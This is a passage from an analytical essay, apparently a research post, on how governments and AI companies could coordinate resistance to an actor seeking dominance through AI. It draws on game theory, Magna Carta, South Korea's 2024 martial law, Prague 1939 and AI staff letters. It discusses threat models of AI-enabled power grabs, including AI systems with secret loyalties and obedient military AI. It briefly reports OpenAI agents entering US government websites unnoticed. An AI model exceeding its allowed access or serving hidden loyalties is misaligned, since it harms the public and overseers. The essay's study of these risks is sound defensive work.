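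A small coalition has one advantage over a crowd, because each member can be decisive. If bystanders share the gains, an organiser who needs three resisters should tell a hesitating government that two have joined and that the effort will fail without a third. Telling it that four have joined would give it a reason to stay out. In the Hong Kong experiment, students heard how many others planned to march but not how many the march needed.

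Organisers should also be careful about relying on promises, because many people who plan to protest don't. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march and 3% did. The researchers suggest that some may have stayed away because a well-known bookseller withdrew from leading the march that morning, after threats to his safety. In the German climate study, about 35% of respondents planned or were leaning towards taking part, and 11% went to the event in their city. Even if everyone who went had been in the first group, only about 11 in every 35 followed through. If four partners in the five-member game all promised to resist but kept their word at that rate, the fifth member would have only a 37% chance of at least two allies. Governments that sign a treaty probably keep their word more often than people who answer a survey, but a member that needs a 60% chance would want evidence of that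 before relying on it.

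## What turns a step towards domination into a signal everyone recognises?

Partners who intend to keep their promises can still fail each other if they disagree about when the promises apply. One government may see a power grab where another sees an ordinary reform, and an aspiring dominant actor gains from prolonging the disagreement. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this problem with a ruler as the actor and the ruler's citizens as the potential coalition.

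### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A sovereign needs the support of at least one of two groups. If it tries to violate either group's rights, the attempt fails when both groups challenge it. If only one group does, the attempt succeeds and that group ends up worse off than if it had not challenged the sovereign.

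Cason and Mui (2012) assigned payoffs to the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* so that they could run it as an experiment. If the leader successfully wrongs a victim, the victim loses 6 and the leader gains only 3, because half of what the leader takes is destroyed. Suppose also that anyone who challenges the leader loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds.

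If the leader robs both groups, each loses 6 by submitting, 1 by joining a successful challenge and 7 by challenging alone. A group should challenge if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in six. The leader can avoid a joint challenge by robbing only A and giving B 1 of the 3 taken. B then gains 1 by keeping quiet and loses 1 by helping A to win. A knows that B won't help, so A submits too. The leader gets 2 instead of 6 but meets no resistance.

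The same tactic works in the five-member game, where the sixth actor would have to buy off three members. The rewards could be small, because a member that is 70% sure of success expects to gain only 0.1 by resisting and will stay out for any reward above that.

Weingast's remedy relies on the groups facing the sovereign repeatedly, so B defends A because it may need A's help later. With the payoffs above, helping A leaves B 2 worse off than keeping quiet, while A's help in a later attack on B would leave B 5 better off. If A will help only a group that has helped it, B should help A once it thinks a later attack on itself is more than 40% likely.

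But leaders also remember who resisted. In Cason and Mui's experiment, they targeted beneficiaries who had sided with the victim, and they still played one responder against the other at least half the time. When the researchers shuffled the players' labels each round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had challenged, beneficiaries became significantly more likely to resist. Letting the two responders privately tell each other what they intended also substantially reduced divide-and-conquer, and the beneficiary's message mattered most. Cason and Mui later replaced each individual with a group and found the same rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer. That is mildly encouraging for applying the results to organisations, though a group in a laboratory has much less to lose than a government.

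### Why the line has to be agreed beforehand

The rules of the game in the experiment defined when the leader had wronged someone, so players didn't have to argue about it as citizens do. Mittal and Weingast observe in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that people with different interests disagree about what their rights are and how government should work, which makes spontaneous coordination almost impossible.

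Disagreement over whether an act is a violation protects the actor even from those who are certain that it is. Suppose each member of the five-member coalition has a 40% chance of reading an ambiguous act as a bid for dominance, independently of the others, and would be willing to resist if it did. A member that reads it that way sees only a 52% chance that at least two of its four partners agree. It needs a 60% chance to resist, so it stays out. The actor can therefore avoid resistance by leaving enough members unsure how the others will read the act, even if it persuades no one that the act was acceptable.

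Coalition members could coordinate using what Schelling called a focal point, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. In the 1950s he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is a better choice than 11:40 only because people expect each other to think of it.

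Mittal and Weingast think a constitution can coordinate resistance by marking certain acts as the ones to resist. Leeson and Suarez (2016) argue in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* that the limits on a ruler have to be clear and public, so that a breach becomes common knowledge among the citizens and the ruler knows what will provoke them.

A clear breach isn't enough on its own to unite people against a ruler. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter that gave England's Jews the right to live in the country and move about it freely, and in 1290 Edward I expelled them. Hardly anyone could have misunderstood that breach, but Leeson and Suarez point out that the charter did nothing for the groups whose help a rebellion would have needed. The citizens were divided, as in Weingast's account, but without the ruler bribing one group to accept the abuse of another.

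The ruler must also gain something from staying within the limits. King John accepted the original Magna Carta of 1215 under duress, and one clause let 25 barons seize his castles. He repudiated it within 90 days. Later versions dropped that clause, and the charter of 1225 lasted. Leeson and Suarez conclude that only the reissued charter met all their conditions, though they don't claim to have identified every reason for its success.

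Situations will arise that no charter foresaw. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that a community that punishes offenders without a central enforcer needs one shared standard of what to punish and an institution able to state it. Mittal and Weingast say the Supreme Court does part of this job in the United States, since its opinions can create new focal points if they attract wide support. A coalition of AI holders has no such court. It also has little guidance on how to create focal points, since Mittal and Weingast admit that too little is known about where they come from. Many come from pacts between rival elites during a crisis, and Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses England's Glorious Revolution as a main example. A coalition that waits for a crisis to produce its focal point might act too late.

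### Many small steps

An actor that knows which step would provoke resistance can approach it gradually. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to him and quotes Schelling's description of Cold War intrusions that begin on a scale "too small to provoke a reaction" and grow by imperceptible degrees.

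Suppose the sixth actor splits its bid into ten steps, and each step permanently reduces every member's payoff by 0.1. Resisting still reduces a member's payoff by 0.6, so a member that considers one step at a time never resists. A member that looks ahead sees that stopping the first step would save it the full 1, and resists if it is at least 60% sure of success. But each step it lets pass leaves less to save. By the third step only 0.8 is left, so it needs to be 75% sure. By the fifth it needs to be certain, and from the sixth onwards it would lose more by resisting than it could save, even if success were certain.

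Far-sighted members must therefore act during one of the first five steps, and they must all choose the same one. If each picked one of those five at random, and the actor crushed anyone who moved without enough allies, a member would have only an 18% chance of acting alongside at least two others. The coalition needs one early step that stands out from the rest.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains why it is hard to make a stand at an unremarkable step. If the United States let the Soviet Union have California and then fought for Texas, he writes, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because by giving up the first state the Americans had all but told them they could have the second. He adds that the Mississippi would be a slightly less implausible place to stop than any other line between the river and the continental divide. People can hold a line better if it marks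 a difference in kind. (Some historians see Germany's occupation of Prague in 1939 as such a line, a case that comes up later.)

A coalition may also penalise the first member to object. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) models the slow erosion of democracies such as Hungary and Turkey, where leaders often weakened a constraint without breaking any written law. Besides defenders and disrupters of institutions, the model includes people who leave norm-breakers unpunished and penalise anyone who confronts them. If a government objected to one small step in a series, some of its partners would probably respond this way, calling it alarmist or accusing it of escalating. The model assumes that the people who leave norm-breakers unpunished are the same people who penalise those who confront them, which seems plausible but still needs testing.

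Stolen elections show the advantage of a single large event. People may put up with an abusive regime for years and then protest in large numbers over one fraudulent count. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013) cites the political scientist Joshua Tucker's explanation that fraud gives citizens a focal point. Older grievances arose at different times and affected different people, whereas the fraud affects all citizens at once.

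### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, took one very large step in public when he declared martial law. The country had last been under martial law between 1979 and 1981, when soldiers killed many protesters in Gwangju.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:25 pm | Yoon declares martial law on live television and accuses the opposition of anti-state activities |
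| Before 11 pm | Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, calls the declaration wrong and promises to stop it |
| About 11 pm | A military decree bans political activity, including the National Assembly's, and puts the media under military control. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreams his journey to the Assembly and asks citizens to gather there |
| Shortly before midnight | Special forces begin landing at the Assembly by helicopter |
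| About 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the building, while staff block their way with furniture |
| About 1 am | The 190 members who have got in, out of 300, vote unanimously to end martial law |
| About 4:30 am | Yoon announces on television that he is lifting it |

Yoon declared martial law in a public address, and Koreans knew what martial law had meant the last time. Broadcasters kept working despite the decree, so people at home could see the crowd at the National Assembly's gates and its members climbing over the fence.

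The constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so members didn't have to debate what to do or where to meet. They needed 151 members in one room and could count them as they arrived.

In Weingast's model, the group to watch would be Yoon's own party, which had the most to gain from keeping quiet. Eighteen of its members voted against him that night. But the opposition parties held 192 seats and could have passed the motion without them, so the vote didn't test whether the favoured group would defend the other one. Yoon couldn't do without the soldiers and police. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the troops and police carried out their orders passively.

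Those who agreed that Yoon's declaration of martial law was a violation still disagreed about the penalty. Four days after the declaration, nearly all of his party boycotted a vote to impeach him, and the motion fell short of the 200 votes required. A second motion passed a week later with 204 votes.

A public breach of a known line can still succeed. Yoon faced a hostile majority in the Assembly, sent only several hundred soldiers there and left the phone networks running. A better-prepared president might have won. In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori announced on television in April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress. The army backed him, polls showed that most Peruvians approved, and he stayed in power until 2000. When President Pedro Castillo made much the same announcement on television in December 2022, the army didn't back him, Congress removed him within hours and the police arrested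 him. Both announcements were equally public and let people coordinate, but in 1992 many of them coordinated on supporting the president.

### What would be a bright line for AI?

Yoon's declaration was a dated text with a known author, but somebody gaining power through AI might do it by signing contracts, buying computer chips and replacing staff, which governments and companies do every day. A bright line here would be a limit clear enough that every AI holder could tell when someone had crossed it, and would expect the others to recognise it too.

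Forethought proposes eight rules for the legitimate use of AI. They are meant mainly to govern how AI systems behave and who controls them. A coalition could also try to use them as alarms, though some would work much better than others.

| Proposed rule | Could outsiders agree that someone had broken it? |
|---|---|
| AI systems should follow the law | Sometimes, but the parties may dispute what the law allows |
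| No one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup | With difficulty, because "enough" is a matter of degree and armies keep their command systems secret |
| AI systems should refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert secret loyalties | Rarely, because a hidden loyalty is designed to escape notice |
| Militaries should not rely on a single AI provider | Often, if they publish their contracts |
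| Defenders should use powerful cyber capabilities to secure critical systems before wide release | Partly, because a release is visible but the defensive work may not be |
| AI-enabled weapons development needs substantial government oversight | Partly, if the overseers can say publicly that someone has bypassed them |
| Developers should share strategic and general intellectual capabilities widely | Partly, because "widely" is vague but cutting off someone's access is not |
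| Government AI should not serve partisan interests | Rarely, because supporters and opponents would disagree |

With the last rule in particular, people may judge a breach by whether their own party is in power. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* cites a survey in which people were more supportive of norm-eroding policies when their own party held power. The public might therefore split evenly over whether a partisan AI system is a scandal or good administration.

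Forethought is uncertain which rules would work best and raises several difficulties. It isn't clear how an AI system should interpret the law when the parties make contradictory claims. Some acts that would help a coup are legal. Others are hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying, or look suspicious only when someone reviews many sessions together. Very cautious rules would also greatly reduce productivity, which would give a leader a good excuse to scrap them.

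The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Everyone can understand that threshold, but it measures the size of a training run, which is weak evidence of whether anyone is becoming too powerful to stop.

Turning a vague limit into an event might work better. Forethought wants independent auditors to have deep access to AI projects. If AI holders agreed to admit auditors on fixed dates and to announce each visit, a refusal would be as easy to recognise as a missed election. The coalition would only have to agree on whether the auditors had got in, even if its members disagreed about how dangerous the project was. It would also have to settle its response in advance, as South Korea's constitution did. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal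 from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Other governments recognised what this meant and negotiated for years, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

An actor can also use any bright line to judge how far it can safely go. A company that must admit auditors to its largest data centre may move its most sensitive work to a smaller one. This is a reason to have several lines and to revise them, although each revision reopens the argument about what counts as a violation.

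### Losing influence without an alarming event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without anyone openly seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, each company and government has good reason to use it, and those that hold back may lose to competitors. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and little from taxes on wages, has less reason to care what its citizens want. These losses of control can also reinforce each other, for instance if firms that employ few people use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

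This case is harder than salami tactics because no single actor need be taking the small steps. Weingast's groups can unite against a sovereign, but here each coalition member would be adding a little to the problem and collecting B's reward for it, so accusing any one of them would seem arbitrary.

Governments could still create a focal point by choosing a statistic in advance, such as the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on work, and agreeing to act if it fell below a set level. Publishing the statistic would be a public event even if the decline was gradual. Egyptians had no such event while their loaves were shrinking. But by the time the statistic fell that far, each government might depend so heavily on AI that it would lose more than it gained by reversing course, as happens after the fifth step in the ten-step example. Kulveit and colleagues are also describing a possible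 future, and voters might well object to losing their jobs long before they lost their influence.

Gradual erosion could make a later power grab much easier, even if nobody had planned one. When South Korea's president declared martial law on 3 December 2024, much depended on soldiers who were slow to carry out their orders. Suppose a country had replaced most of its soldiers with obedient AI systems through a series of individually sensible budget decisions. If its president then declared martial law on live television, everyone could recognise the power grab, but the troops would no longer hesitate. Such a country would have to draw the line much earlier, when the army decided whose orders its machines would obey.

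## Do these models fit a coalition of a few governments and companies?

Most of the models so far describe crowds, in which no single person makes much difference. A coalition of AI holders might have five or ten members whose leaders know each other. They could create common knowledge in one meeting, whereas millions of citizens need a broadcast or a crowded public square. But each member also makes far more difference than one person in a crowd.

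Suppose success takes 400,000 people from a crowd of a million, and each person independently has a 45% chance of joining. About 450,000 will join, so success is practically certain. In the five-member game, the same 45% gives a member only a 61% chance of finding the two allies it needs. If the coalition needs all five members to succeed, each partner must be at least 88% likely to resist for a member to have a 60% chance of success. One government can then stop the effort by refusing, or demand large concessions for agreeing.

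The members are also organizations, whose leaders need other people's cooperation. A president may need a legislature and an army, and a chief executive needs a board, investors and staff. Suppose each leader is 90% likely to decide to resist, and the people each leader depends on are 70% likely to go along. Each member then resists with a probability of 63%. If three resisters out of five are enough, a member that resists has an 85% chance that at least two of the other four will too. If the coalition needs all five, the chance that the other four resist is 16%, compared with 66% if the leaders could decide alone. Leaders can reassure each other about their own intentions by talking, but they can't promise what their parliaments or engineers will do.

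### Coalitions against the leading power

Great powers, the few strongest states of their time, offer centuries of evidence on small coalitions. Political scientists use the term "balancing" for states allying to stop one of them from dominating the rest. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied balancing in Europe from 1495 to 1999, and also asked whether states balance against the leading sea power. The table combines results from their papers *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) and *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010).

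| Leading power | Did other great powers form coalitions against it? |
|---|---|
| A land power close to dominating Europe | Yes, systematically |
| A weaker leading land power in Europe | Not systematically |
| The leading sea power | Much less often, and the coalitions became fewer and smaller as power became more concentrated |

States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. In their view, this makes it unsurprising that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

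European powers tended to leave moderately strong leading states alone and combine against very strong ones, which is the reverse of what the regime-change game predicts. In the game, a stronger actor meets less resistance because beating it takes more people. The prediction fails because the game fixes the gain from success at 1, whereas stopping a state close to dominating Europe was worth more to its neighbours, who could lose their independence. If stopping it is worth 3, a member that loses 0.6 by resisting needs a 20% chance of success instead of 60%.

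This is only partly reassuring. Governments waited until the danger was large, and an actor with rapidly improving AI might leave them much less time than Louis XIV did. A company that sells AI to everyone also looks more like a sea power than a land power. Its customers want to keep their access, so they may keep siding with it until late.

Forming a coalition doesn't guarantee success, either. *Collections* (2023), a historian's essay on coalitions against rising powers, counts two, arguably three, that Rome defeated on its way to dominating the Mediterranean. The Greek cities also failed to contain Macedon. Scholars disagree about how reliably European states opposed even Napoleon, since several sided with him or tried to stay out of his way.

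### Prague, March 1939

By the autumn of 1938, many people already expected Hitler to take more territory. Germany had annexed Austria in March. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let it have the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had called this his last territorial demand in Europe. In a British poll that October, more than four in five people didn't believe him. The *News Chronicle*, which normally published the pollster's results, withheld this result.

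Governments knew more than the public did. They were watching Germany rearm, and in January 1939 British ministers heard reports that Hitler might attack the Netherlands. British and French intelligence also received warnings of a move against what remained of Czechoslovakia.

German troops entered Prague on 15 March. Hitler had now openly broken an agreement less than six months old. He had also taken a land where most people weren't German, so he could no longer claim to want only to unite Germans. Governments that already doubted him could see that others would now find it hard to keep trusting him.

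| Date in 1939 | What followed |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, asks whether this is "a step in the direction of an attempt to dominate the world by force" |
| 20 March | Britain proposes a joint declaration with France, Poland and the Soviet Union, but Poland won't sign alongside the Soviet Union |
| 31 March | Britain and France promise to support Poland if Germany threatens its independence |
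| 13 April | They give similar promises to Greece and Romania, after Italy invades Albania |
| 26 April | Britain announces peacetime conscription |

The sequence looks like a public event turning shared knowledge into common knowledge. It also shows how much one member can matter in a small coalition, since Poland's refusal was enough to end the four-power plan. In August the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany that secretly divided Poland between them, much as Weingast's sovereign buys off one of two groups. Support at home mattered too. When war came in September, South Africa's prime minister wanted to stay neutral, but parliament overruled him by 80 votes to 67.

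Historians have good reasons to doubt that the German occupation of Prague was the turning point. Simon Newman argued in 1976 that Britain's promise to Poland continued an existing policy of resisting German expansion in eastern Europe. Chamberlain had already pledged in February to support France if anyone threatened its vital interests. His first response to the occupation was mild. He told Parliament on 15 March that Britain's guarantee to Czechoslovakia had lapsed because the state had broken up, and that he would keep seeking peace. He hardened his tone two days later, after politicians and newspapers criticized him.

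Other events pushed him in the same direction. Romania's envoy in London wrongly reported that Germany had given his country an ultimatum, and rumours of an attack on Poland then spread. Britain also had more modern fighters and better radar than at the time of Munich, which reduced the losses it could expect from resisting. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler had exploited a crisis in Slovakia instead of following a plan. If he was right, people at the time read too much into the occupation of Prague, but they could still use it to coordinate.

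These doubts make it hard to credit the German occupation of Prague alone with changing British policy. It seems more likely to have made trust in Hitler very hard to defend in public, which sped up a change already under way. Even then, the coalition formed too late to prevent war, and the Soviet Union and the United States joined only after Germany and Japan attacked them in 1941.

*The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites the wartime alliance as evidence that rivals can unite against an urgent threat. It lists six other examples, including Athens and Sparta against Persia. But every case listed is a coalition that formed, so the list can't show how often rivals fail to unite. MIRI acknowledges that critics could object that the threat from AI isn't clear, external or defeatable.

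### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Cascades can also happen inside a single coalition member. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning, staff were threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports about 500 signatures at first. McKay's updates in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* follow the count through the day, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives Monday's final figure.

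| Monday 20 November | Signatures, out of about 770 staff |
|---|---|
| First reports | about 500 |
| 11:45 am | more than 650 |
| 2:11 pm | more than 700 |
| 6:58 pm | more than 737 |
| End of the day | 747 |

The directors hadn't given way by then, but OpenAI announced Altman's return late the next day.

The table's counts start too late to show whether the signatures followed a threshold cascade. About two thirds of the staff had signed before anyone published a number, so the table leaves out the stage at which the lack of an early mover could have stopped the letter. The later signers could have been waiting for a large majority, or they could have woken up later and read the same message.

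Signing was also less risky than it might seem. Just after midnight Pacific time that Monday, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and some colleagues would join his company, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. News of the letter came about six and a half hours later. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know* quotes the signatories as writing that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees. If such an offer cut the cost of resisting from 0.6 to 0.1, a signer would need only a 10% chance of success. Staff could also see support building in public, because several of them, including the chief technology officer, posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

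The staff acted against the board, which was supposed to oversee Altman. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, the episode shows that a cascade among insiders can remove a check on a leader. An aspiring dominant actor with popular support inside its own organisation could benefit in the same way.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the September statements

In the second staff letter, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories weren't opposing a dominant actor, so the letter is evidence only about how insiders coordinate.

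*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a coordination problem almost exactly like the five-member game. Its signatories write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination mechanisms.

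The total later reached 1,171, so about 97% of the names were there on the first day. The organisers had evidently collected most of them before publishing, so nobody had to be the first to sign in public. A coalition of governments that lacks an early mover could do the same by exchanging conditional promises and announcing them together. But this letter was an easy case, because Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it and their staff therefore risked little by signing.

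In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. A few days later, on 12 September (US Eastern time), the heads of rival companies came out in favour of slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

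| Time | Statement |
|---|---|
| 10 am | Dario Amodei of Anthropic publishes an essay calling for the pacing of AI development |
| About 11 am | Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, writes that "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 pm | Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees |
| 7 pm | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the direction correct |

A threshold model would predict Musk's change of position within an hour if he had been waiting for a rival to move. But in an interview the day before, Altman had put off OpenAI's stock market listing because of safety work, so he was already moving in this direction. All four were also under the same pressure, and may have been reacting to that rather than to each other. Berkowitz notes that elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to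 avoid rules it disliked.

Agreeing in public was much easier for the AI companies than slowing down. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Either company could take that step alone, but a company that slowed down would lose ground if the others carried on.

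On 29 September, company executives and President Donald Trump signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. With oversight this weak, each company can know that the others have made the commitment but not whether they are keeping it.

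### Is coordination easier than people assume?

Grace (2026) named the same four men in *An easy coordination problem?*, five months before the September statements. All four say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, yet they seem to accept that competition forces them to race. Grace asks what exactly the difficulty is. She thinks that if the four talked and decided they wanted to pause together, they could probably get the cooperation of other necessary people and work out how to verify and police a deal.

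She takes the same approach to China. Its leader is one of the necessary people, but she asks whether the executives really can't reach him, whether he is beyond reason or incentives, and whether they have nothing he wants. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one was on a team that won a world championship in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She doubts that they are trying as hard as they could.

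The September statements support part of her case, since the four quickly reached public agreement. They also point to obstacles she leaves out. ABC News lists competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. His willingness to slow further therefore depends on China's government, which hadn't joined. Grace could fairly reply that nobody knows how firmly China would refuse until someone makes a serious offer.

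Her argument is weaker against an aspiring dominant actor. All four companies could benefit from a shared slowdown, so they have a reason to seek a deal. If one of them were trying to dominate the others, it would also be in the talks. It could use them to find out who was willing to resist, and prolong them while it grew stronger.

### Would a government see a company's takeover coming?

A government that could stop a company by itself wouldn't need a coalition. The forecast in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026) relies heavily on the assumption that one government could do this. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model.

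Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus keeps that figure low mainly because the company's home government could watch the company's power grow and step in. The government can do so only if it notices in time, can still act, and chooses to.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the constitution lets the US government seize private property, including company shares, if it pays just compensation. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing, but Porcaro thinks the government might get control for much less. Shareholders could dispute the price in court.

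Legal power helps only while officials can enforce it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes a future in which police and armies depend on one company's AI because nothing else can defend against it. She compares relying on that AI, if it were loyal to the chief executive, to relying on foreign double agents. The company might also keep its best system for itself and use it to develop weapons. She expects this danger mainly if AI greatly speeds up AI research, since a lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability. A government that can stop a company now might therefore be unable to do so a year later.

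Noticing in time is also harder than the forecast suggests. Governments can see revenue and data centres, but a company can hide what its internal models can do. The September commitment doesn't require companies to report to any public authority. Görgen adds that in mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. The intrusion wasn't a bid for power, but a government that relies on a company's reports can't learn from them what the company has missed.

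As a rough illustration of how much depends on noticing, suppose a government has a 90% chance of noticing in time, a 90% chance of still having the means to stop the company if it notices, and a 90% chance of using them if it has them. It would then stop the company 73% of the time. If its chance of noticing were only 60%, it would succeed 49% of the time, and the company's chance of getting past it would almost double, from 27% to 51%. If the forecast's 8% rose in proportion, it would become about 15%. The forecast doesn't use these numbers, but its low figure for companies would be similarly sensitive to the chance of noticing if government oversight is the main obstacle.

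The government might also work with the company. The two largest routes in the forecast are a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, and an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. Heads of government are involved in most of the total risk, so the low figure for companies offers a coalition little reassurance. If a president and a company worked together, legislators, judges, soldiers and rival companies would have to resist without the government's help. Democracies overtaken by an autocracy would need each other, as Britain and its possible allies did in March 1939.

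## How can control of information keep opponents from coordinating?

An actor that expects resistance can try to change what its opponents believe about its strength and about each other. Economists have found that propaganda is hard to discount, even for people who know they are hearing it. In theory, an actor with full control over what its opponents hear could stop them from resisting even when they all know that together they would win.

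### Exaggerating strength

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) adds propaganda to the regime-change game in which each citizen has a slightly inaccurate private report of the regime's strength. The regime knows its true strength and can secretly raise the average report by pressuring editors and media owners. A regime with a strength of 0.3 might spend resources to raise the average report to 0.45. Citizens know that regimes do this and what resources it takes, but they can't see how much a particular regime has exaggerated.

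Citizens can't correct for propaganda by subtracting a fixed amount from what they hear, because regimes exaggerate their strength by different amounts. The weakest don't exaggerate because they would fall anyway, and the strongest don't need to. In the simplest version of Edmond's model, where each extra bit of exaggeration costs the same, all the regimes in between try to appear equally strong. A citizen who receives a report close to that level can't tell whether the regime is really that strong or is a weaker one copying it.

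Citizens also can't pool what they know. If exaggeration gets steadily more expensive and reports are very precise, stronger regimes always produce higher reports. A single agent deciding for all the citizens could then infer the regime's true strength from the report, and would overthrow every regime that the citizens could beat together. Citizens who decide separately, each guessing how the others will read their own reports, overthrow almost none. Five governments that share their intelligence and decide together should therefore be much harder to mislead than many citizens deciding separately.

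Better private information can make a crowd's problem worse. The table applies Edmond's equations to a case in which attacking lowers a citizen's payoff by 0.6, and exaggerating by 0.1 lowers the regime's payoff as much as facing another 10% of the citizens does.

| Typical error in a citizen's information | Regimes that fall without propaganda | Regimes that fall with propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | strength below 0.40 | strength below 0.35 |
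| 0.1 | strength below 0.40 | strength below 0.25 |
| 0.05 | strength below 0.40 | strength below 0.16 |
| 0.02 | strength below 0.40 | strength below 0.08 |

When citizens have precise information, their reports cluster tightly around the average. A regime just below the cutoff then needs only a slight exaggeration to move most of them from attacking to staying home. If the reports were widely scattered, the same exaggeration would change few decisions. As the typical error approaches zero, every regime with any strength survives.

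Edmond separates the quantity of information from its reliability. More media outlets give each citizen more reports to average, so errors shrink and the regime benefits. More reliable outlets give more weight to the truth and less to pleasing the regime. If outlets that had cared only about pleasing the regime started giving the truth equal weight, the regime would have to push twice as hard to shift their reports by the same amount. This would double the cost of its propaganda, and Edmond measures reliability by this cost.

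More reports help the regime and greater reliability hurts it, but a given percentage rise in reliability has twice the effect of the same rise in quantity. Quadrupling the number of reports only halves the typical error, and so halves the exaggeration the regime needs. Doubling the cost of exaggerating cancels that gain. In the second row of the table, doubling the number of outlets would lower the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.20. Doubling reliability as well would raise it to 0.30, and propaganda would save fewer regimes than before either change.

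This could explain why Nazi Germany subsidised cheap radios. By 1939, 70% of German households owned one, the highest proportion in the world, and the government completely controlled what they heard. Edmond suggests that social media may raise both the quantity and the reliability of information, which would hurt regimes if the two rose by similar percentages. But Edmond supports this with historical examples and doesn't measure either change, so it is unclear which has been larger.

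Independent outlets don't always help a regime's opponents coordinate. In some of Edmond's numerical examples, giving citizens more information that the regime couldn't manipulate slightly improved the regime's chances of survival. Citizens ignore the propaganda only when the independent information is much more precise than their other information.

### Telling each member something different

The regime in Edmond's model can only shift everyone's reports in the same direction. Li, Song and Zhao (2021), in *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, study a regime that can choose exactly what to tell each person. They find that it does best by telling some people roughly how strong it is and others that it is slightly stronger, which works better than any public message.

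The result also applies to the five-member coalition, where resisting still costs 0.6. Suppose the actor is invincible with probability 0.2, medium (strength 0.6) with probability 0.4, and weak (strength 0.2) with probability 0.4. The actor falls only if the share resisting exceeds its strength, so beating a medium actor takes four members and beating a weak one takes two.

If the actor says nothing, there is an 80% chance that all five together could beat it. Each member needs only 60%, so they can all resist, and the actor survives only when it is invincible. (They could also all stay out, but Li and colleagues assume that members settle on whichever stable outcome has the most resistance. The actor's scheme therefore has to work even against an optimistic coalition.)

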